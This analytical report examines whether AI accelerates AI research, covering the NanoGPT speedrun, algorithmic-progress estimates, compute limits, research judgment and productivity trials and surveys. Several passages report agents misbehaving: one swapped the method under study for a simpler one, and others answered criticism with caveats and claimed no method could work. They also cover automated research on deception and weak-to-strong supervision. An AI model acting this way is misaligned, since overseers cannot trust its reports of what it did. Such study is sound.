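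This is good evidence that AI has become much better at optimizing code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The company warns against that reading because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that can be made 52 times faster was running at less than 2% of its potential speed, and frontier companies have presumably tuned their own training code far beyond that point.

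The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Participants start from code that people have already improved a great deal. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In a July 2026 study, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labor, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record and on interviews with two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the time.

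The early records had cost only about $200 per 1%, because participants could copy techniques from existing research. After that, the cost stayed surprisingly stable while the training time halved. METR calls all these estimates highly uncertain, since they leave out work such as reading and casual discussion with other contributors.

At that price, improvements would be worth far more to a frontier laboratory than they cost. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on development compute outside its final training runs, so a 1% saving would have been worth $45 million. The laboratory would have bought as many such savings as it could find, so the remaining ones must be much harder to find, harder to verify, or useful only for a small part of the work.

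METR also gave the problem to six AI models, spending up to $10,000 on each run. It then calculated the budget human labor would have needed to produce the same improvement. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 that budget was zero, because their apparent gains were noise. For the four newer models it ranged from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, an improvement of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged that around 60% of that gain came from changes worth accepting, and described the models' contributions as mostly adjusting settings.

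These results depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, the figure for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if the same gain took $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. Newer models may also do better. *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.69% on OpenAI's own NanoGPT evaluation, compared with 2.65% for GPT-5.5. However, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%, so it is hard to know how far to trust these scores.

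Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, so even if the models had cost nothing, the same money would have paid for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many experiments. The two human contributors had each spent just $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all of their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR thinks its setup was inefficient because it gave the agents constant access to 32 chips. Still, cheap coding labor didn't save compute in this case. The agents used far more than people did, apparently to make up for a lack of good ideas about what to try.

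Both tasks leave out much of what makes frontier research expensive. Someone else has chosen the goal and the measure of success, and a test takes minutes. Nobody has to keep thousands of chips working together for months, or find out whether a model that predicts text better is also more useful. METR notes that confirming an improvement to a frontier model's pretraining may take millions of dollars of compute. But some small-scale discoveries do transfer. The Muon optimizer, a method for updating a model during training, began in the NanoGPT contest, and many other developers have since adopted it.

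### Improvements that need scale

Muon may be a favorable example. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. A lab that tested it only on small models could have dropped it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this may be true of much of the field's progress. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

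Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an early form of the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A later correction to how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data multiplies the savings by 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

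That is a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the researchers acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. They ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. The exact factors could be far off. But the Transformer's advantage grew within the range they measured, so at least one very important improvement would have looked modest in a single small-scale test.

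Free engineering could partly solve this problem. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage by training only small models, in several sizes, and looking at the trend. If code cost nothing, a team could do the same for every promising idea. But trends can also mislead. An influential 2020 study drew the wrong rule from its experiments, which is why the correction worth a factor of 3.7 was needed. Later researchers attributed the error to the study's small models, uncounted parameters, and poorly chosen training settings. More careful engineering might have prevented the last two problems, but fixing the first required bigger runs.

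The same experiments suggest that many small savings may not multiply. The individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. A laboratory that used free engineering to collect hundreds of small improvements would probably get less than the product of their separate effects.

Scale can also limit the value of a discovery after a team has made it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute:

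capability = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 100, doubling A changes nothing, because there isn't enough training compute to use the better algorithm. Doubling both quadruples capability. Real progress is surely less rigid than this.

### Ceilings and growth spurts

Some savings run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel running at 50% efficiency, which better code can make at most twice as fast. Even if every experiment ran twice as fast as a result, algorithmic progress would increase by a factor of 1.37 under Greenblatt's 2026 formula.

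Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. The difficulty is that a laboratory needs many of them at once, and AI may speed up work on only some. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

Here A is overall efficiency, and A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose that in reinforcement learning, half of the compute goes to updating the model (A1) and half to generating attempts (A2). Setting both A1 and A2 to 2 makes A equal to 1. If AI helps engineers improve only the generation of attempts, A2 rises while A1 stays at 2.

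| Improvement in generating attempts | A2 | Overall efficiency (A) | Generation's share of the remaining cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 times | 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 10 times | 20 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | 200 | 1.98 | 1% |

The first fourfold improvement makes the whole process 1.6 times as efficient, but going from 10 times to 100 times raises overall efficiency by less than a tenth. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of working time. Overall efficiency can never exceed twice its original level unless updating the model also takes less compute. The early gains are what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, and someone who saw only those gains might expect them to continue.

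They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. It should help less with new model designs, which take large training runs to evaluate. If so, free engineering would quickly reduce the compute use that is easiest to measure, and a growing share of the remaining compute would go to the experiments that are hardest to shrink.

### Long runs and the cost of running agents

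Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a long training run to finish before it can learn everything from it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this delay and the fixed supply of experiment compute as the two major obstacles to explosive progress without new hardware. It responds to both by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so laboratories could progressively shorten them.

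Forethought estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months. After a year at that pace, a company could reproduce the result of a 90-day run in about 22 days on the same chips, or train for 90 days and get a better model. The efficiency gain can't fully provide both a shorter run and a better model, and companies have often wanted the better model. Free engineering would make the choice easier by bringing efficiency gains sooner and preventing crashes, but companies would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

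Coding agents also compete with experiments for chips. Their share of research compute at OpenAI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. It must have started at 1% or less, but how large it became depends on the starting point. For example, a share of 0.01% would have grown to 1%, and a share of 0.5% to 50%. Over the same period, OpenAI's internal use of AI agents rose about 22-fold, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). The company cautions that these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

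Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the agents must speed up the staff's labor to make up for the compute they use. If they take 10% of the compute that would otherwise go to experiments, they need to make labor only 1.09 times as fast to keep algorithmic progress from slowing down. If they take half, they need to make it about 1.8 times as fast, which is more than the 1.55 Greenblatt guessed for Anthropic in April 2026. A company would presumably notice before it let agents take so much compute that progress slowed, though the slowdown might not be easy to detect without a comparison group.

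## Research judgment as the scarce input

A laboratory's chips limit how many experiments it can run, however well it uses them. Suppose the limit is 100 a month and 5% of experiments succeed, each producing a method worth keeping. If engineers can code only 60 experiments a month, the laboratory makes 3 discoveries, and free engineering raises that to 5. Coding even faster adds nothing, because no chips are left to run the extra experiments. Raising the success rate to 10%, however, doubles the discoveries to 10.

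The success rate depends on research judgment. A team that misreads one success in five as a failure loses a fifth of its discoveries, however fast it codes. The AI Futures Model treats judgment as a multiplier for the same reason. Counting discoveries may understate the value of judgment, since one idea like the Transformer can matter more than hundreds of small improvements.

### Why judgment may stay scarce

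The eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how fast automation would come, but all expected it to focus over the next five years on coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Two thought that by 2029 agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. One of the pessimists considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

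They reasoned that someone can usually check whether a bug is gone, and that an AI that fixes only familiar bugs is already useful. Interpreting a result, however, may require reasoning about a new situation, and a wrong conclusion can misdirect everything that follows. They were less sure about detailed planning, such as turning an adviser's idea into a series of experiments. Some considered this fairly formulaic, and senior researchers already delegate some of it.

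Researchers may also lack the data to train AI in judgment. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay by Iyer and a fellow research assistant, describes Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda's view that people learn judgment from examples, and that some learn more from each example than others. AI models have read far more papers than any person. But Iyer points out that it is hard to build a training exercise in choosing research questions, because nobody can rerun the history of a field to see where another choice would have led.

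*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) identifies another gap in the data. It cites two mathematicians who found that a model was often overconfident in existing methods. They attributed this to the mathematical literature, which rarely explains why an obvious approach fails. AI papers probably have the same gap. A laboratory's private records of failed experiments could help fill it, so this obstacle may be smaller for frontier companies than for anyone else.

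Iyer also discusses a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares an AI agent to a robot picking apples. The robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but it can't reach higher ones. Sending it out a second time doesn't double the harvest. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about a week of professional work. If they are right, running more agents helps much less than having one with better ideas.

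### Whether cheap tests can replace good choices

With free engineering, a laboratory could try more ideas instead of choosing better ones. Suppose the laboratory in the example can now code 500 ideas a month. It spends half of its compute on small tests of all 500, each using a tenth of the compute of a full experiment. In these tests, 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones pass. If 5% of the ideas are good, about 68 pass, including 20 good ones. The remaining compute is enough for full experiments on 50 of those 68, which yield about 15 discoveries. The laboratory has tripled its output without improving its researchers' judgment.

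The result depends on the quality of the extra ideas. If researchers were already testing their best 100 ideas and only 1% of the other 400 are good, the same procedure yields about 6 discoveries, barely more than the original 5. The small tests also have to distinguish good ideas from bad ones. If both pass at the same rate, the laboratory wastes half its compute and makes only 2.5 discoveries. This could happen with improvements like the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

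Anthropic is optimistic about this kind of substitution. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On this view, the pace of research depends mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly it gets results. But deciding what to try after something breaks also takes judgment, and Anthropic describes daily research as largely a chain of such decisions. It also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

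Abundant engineering could improve researchers' judgment as well as replace it. Iyer's co-author, freed from much of the routine work, now analyzes data himself and proposes next steps, which he hopes will develop a senior researcher's judgment sooner. In the example, a researcher who sees the results of 100 experiments a month instead of 60 gains experience 1.67 times as fast. Beyond that, the supply of chips limits both learning and discovery. Lessons from old experiments lose value as models change, so some of the new experience only replaces outdated lessons. Researchers may also learn less from each result if, as one of Owen's interviewees feared, they no longer know the code behind it.

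### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turns the question of substitution into a formula. The October 2026 paper divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, and as AI takes over some of them, people move to the ones that remain. Even with unlimited AI labor, research capacity can't exceed

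L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The ceiling rises only when AI takes over more tasks.

In the illustrative research cycle, engineering takes 40 of the team's 60 working hours. If AI does all of the engineering and none of the thinking, α is two thirds. The table shows the resulting ceilings across Tadepalli's range for σ, using Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 to convert labor into algorithmic progress.

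| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Maximum gain in research labor | Gain in algorithmic progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.61 (central value) | 17 times | 4.7 times |
| 0.83 | 640 times | Outside the range where Greenblatt trusts his formula |

With σ at zero, code can't replace any judgment, and the gain is the same threefold increase in labor as before. At the central value, abundant code makes up for much of the shortage of judgment. But that value comes from a model of economy-wide automation, so it is weak evidence about whether running more experiments can replace choosing them well. The conversion to algorithmic progress is also rough, because Tadepalli's model includes compute for running the AI researchers but not for experiments.

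Tadepalli then asks whether AI takes over human tasks fast enough to support a software intelligence explosion with no growth in the human workforce. For that to happen, the share of tasks AI can do and the work it gets from each chip on those tasks must both rise quickly. Both rise fast enough in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion. Work per chip is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, so human-only tasks usually aren't the main obstacle.

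That conclusion depends on how Tadepalli estimates the share of tasks AI can do. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Given the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still requires people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the work that only people can do today would still require them after a year.

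The time a research judgment takes is a poor measure of its difficulty. Owen's interviewees said high-level planning is crucial but takes little time. A researcher may need only an hour to decide that a month-old project is hopeless, and an AI that can write code for a whole day may still get that decision wrong. If much of the remaining human-only work consists of short, difficult decisions, it will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates, and judgment could be the main constraint after all.

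### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested such decisions directly, using 129 sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Each session included a moment when the researcher took a wrong turn. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

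Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than they do. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would win most comparisons only if more than two thirds of researchers' decisions were weak. The second test may be slightly unfair to the models, though, because the judge knew that the researcher's choice had worked and could only guess where the model's suggestion would have led.

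### Research with a score to improve

AI does much better when it can try many ideas and a computer can score each one. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

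In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this approach to ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception and flattery. For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each method on a small model, using one chip for about 30 minutes. An automatic evaluator scored the results, and the agents shared what they learned.

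For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison is weak evidence of whose individual ideas were better. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' winner was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. The study does show that when coding is easy and tests are quick, trying many ideas can beat a good first guess.

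A more telling test of judgment compared 30 runs in which the agents started from one of the researchers' ideas, which they could abandon after a fair try, with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The runs that started from human ideas did no better. But both groups had read the same published research, so even the agents that chose their own direction had plenty of human judgment to draw on. In a single trial on flattery, removing the literature review lowered the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

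Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. Long experiments would also rule out this kind of search. With 30-minute runs, 150 attempts use about 75 chip-hours. If each attempt were a 90-day training run, 150 in a row would take 37 years.

### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no reliable score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when a model that analyzes tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credits for chips to produce a paper.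 The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired failing chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People supplied logins, fixed a bug in the software running the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

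The agents' first ideas were reasonable too, and the authors said these resembled their own early approaches. The problems began when results were disappointing. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and then argued that no method of that kind could work, although it had 110 hours left. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and noticed many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started over, and each left more than half its model budget unspent. More money or faster code would probably not have saved either paper.

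Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still made no original contribution.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also worked for months with far more computing power than the agents had. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they point out, and they have released reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation. Still, biased grading does not easily explain why the agents left budget unspent and ignored criticism.

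### Did engineering arrive first?

AI agents seem to have improved at research engineering, although they still can't do all of it. Agents using 2025 models often failed at the coding. Trehan and Chopra had Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 carry out four research projects that another model had planned, and three failed during implementation or evaluation. In one, the agent treated a slow training run as an error after 1% of the steps and replaced the method under study with a simpler one. The fourth project became a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors. About a year later, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues handled the coding in both of their projects. The two studies used different tasks and software, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

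AI agents at frontier companies still need human help with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't say whether people were correcting code or changing the direction of the work. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model "well below the capability level of our human engineers" on automated AI research.

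How far AI agents' research judgment lags behind their engineering depends heavily on the kind of research. Where experiments are short and a computer can score them, the gap had nearly closed by August 2026, since agents could choose their own directions as well as write the code. In open-ended research, agents could do the engineering for a conference paper but couldn't produce one worth accepting. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, but this is weak evidence for that claim, because planning takes few words even when people do it.

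Nobody can measure the full delay before AI matches good researchers at open-ended work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after its target date for an automated research intern, but the researcher would still work under human supervision. The forecasts from Owen's interviews imply that judgment will remain mostly human until at least 2029. Tadepalli's task-length estimate points to a much shorter delay, but it assumes that quick decisions are easy.

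## Measured gains in engineering output

AI agents may still lag behind good researchers at open-ended work, but companies have used them for coding long enough to measure some effects. Reported results range from a slowdown to 17 times as many lines of code. Some of that spread comes from better models and different workplaces, but much of it comes from people using "productivity" to mean different things.

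### Four answers from one team

Greenblatt's four notions of uplift can yield very different figures for the same week. Suppose each member of a team works 40 hours and, with AI, finishes core project work that would have taken 60 hours without it. That work consists of 20 hours of thinking and meetings, which people still do themselves, and 40 hours of coding, which they leave to agents. They spend their other 20 hours directing the agents, which also produce dashboards, extra tests and exploratory tools. These extras would have taken 340 hours by hand and add almost nothing to the project.

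| Notion of uplift | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed on the tasks now being done | How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | 10 times |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the 400 hours' worth of work did agents do? | 95% |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times more staff would achieve as much without AI? | 2.25 times |
| Serial labor acceleration | How much faster would the staff have to work to achieve as much without AI? | 1.5 times |

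The parallel figure uses the square-root rule from the AI Futures Model, under which 2.25 times the staff get work done 1.5 times as fast. The serial figure depends on the extra work being nearly worthless. If an hour of it were worth a tenth as much as an hour on the core project, serial labor acceleration would be 2.35.

METR (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. METR's analyst treated these estimates as a soft upper bound and believed the true productivity gains were substantially lower. They exclude work done without the agent, and some staff may have had higher estimates because they ran several agents at once.

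The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote, on average, around half of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that run only once. By May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of its merged lines to Claude.

Even a reliable figure for the share of code written by AI would not measure how much more people get done. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. If that had saved developers 29% of their time, output would have risen by 41%, but the researchers estimated an increase of only 3.6%.

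### Trials that assign AI at random

Randomized trials give the cleanest evidence because chance determines which tasks people do with AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%) (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had saved them around a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

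That result came from tools that are now old. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, equivalent to working 1.22 times as fast, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither group's result rules out zero effect.

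METR considers the second trial unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few tasks of that kind can change the estimate considerably. Suppose ten tasks would each take 20 hours without AI. If AI saves 4% on nine of them and cuts the tenth to 2 hours, the total saving is 12.6%, but a trial without the tenth task would measure only 4%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Based on conversations with participants, it believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more.

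Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, and there is no obvious way to divide the hours between them. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the work that suits AI best, but the result would depend on which tasks METR chose.

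### What staff report

Surveys are cheap and can cover people who would never agree to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. For three questions about AI's effect on the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

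One of the value questions was how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, which is close to serial labor acceleration. Another was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire, which is close to parallel labor acceleration. METR expected the second question to produce clearly higher numbers, because extra people have to coordinate, but it didn't. This suggests that many respondents were giving a general impression instead of working out either quantity.

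Some signs also suggest that survey respondents overestimated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the misjudgments in the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

Respondents also guessed that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down. If respondents overstated both figures by the same proportion, AI actually made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in 2026. This correction is only illustrative, because the survey and the trial involved different people and measured different things. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed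 replied, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with newer models. In an early survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. For the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff, who estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%. The mean was 152%, or about 2.5 times their productivity without the model, but the median was 100%, or 2 times. If only one person gave the highest answer, excluding that answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

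In the same survey, five of the 16 respondents said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, or was likely to be able to within three months with better supporting software. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic after further thought.

The figure of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked about output on the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. This was better than a general question about speed because it should exclude most of the dashboards and other extras in the example. Respondents could still misjudge how long their core work would have taken without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The rise from 2 times to 4 times between the two surveys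 doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the samples and questions were different.

Greenblatt's guess for the same company is far lower, at 1.55 times. In his Redwood Research essay, he writes that well-informed employees who have thought carefully about the question probably believe the gain is closer to 1.5 than to 4. He would rather survey such people than a representative sample. METR similarly recommends asking managers or researchers who study productivity inside the company. Greenblatt's guess falls within METR's range of 1.4 to 2, but this agreement is weak support because both rely on people's judgment about a situation they can't observe.

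Errors in these reports carry over into forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reported gains to estimate that AI research productivity has risen by about 9% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In their model, if that figure reached 15%, progress would accelerate even if staff and compute stopped growing. If engineers overstate their gains, the true figure is further below 15% than the estimate.

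### From lines of code to software people use

Code records don't depend on people's memory, but lines of code are a less useful measure than finished work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so engineers have little reason to inflate the number deliberately. Using agents may still inflate it, because agents write long code and make low-value projects easy to start.

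Pull requests are a somewhat better unit. Each is a set of proposed changes to shared code, and colleagues normally review the changes before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

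Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, including the target itself. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level. This combines a jump of about 12% when a developer adopted AI with a larger gain that grew as the developer used it more. The larger gain is less certain, since productive developers may simply use AI more.

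He and colleagues found lower average gains after adoption when they compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted: 1.14 or 1.18 times, depending on the method. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods attribute too much of the rapid growth in early 2026 to general trends at the company, but the size of AI's effect is still much less certain than its direction.

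An increase of 1.46 times is equivalent to saving about a third of the time each pull request used to take. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, a share that on its own might have suggested a tenfold gain.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Developers also worked slightly more days and did more outside normal hours, though the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase seems to reflect real additional work, but these checks don't measure its value.

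Much of the burden fell on reviewers. Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over the reviewing that people no longer did. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality, but that measure can miss problems that build up slowly.

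Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. An AI laboratory would meet some of that expense by using chips that could otherwise run experiments.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced output further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one who was active in the same week a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of output before it. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

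| Output per developer | Autocomplete only | All three generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines code from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, half the value that Amdahl's law implies. If code and human effort have equal weight, unlimited code would raise a stage's output by at most 26%.

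The figure for releases may be too low. It excludes the contribution of agents that work alone, which Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure. Releases also rose gradually after adoption, so a study that follows people for 30 weeks may miss some of the increase. The figure could also be too high, because people may adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made 23% more commits afterward, and part of that increase may have had nothing to do with Docker.

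Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch has not risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

### What these measures get wrong

People who report how much faster they work with AI tend to count everything they now do, including work they took on only because AI made it quick. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI has no effect on the rest of the week's work, that person can report working 3.9 times as fast. The actual gain is the value of the website minus the value of whatever else the person would have done with those hours.

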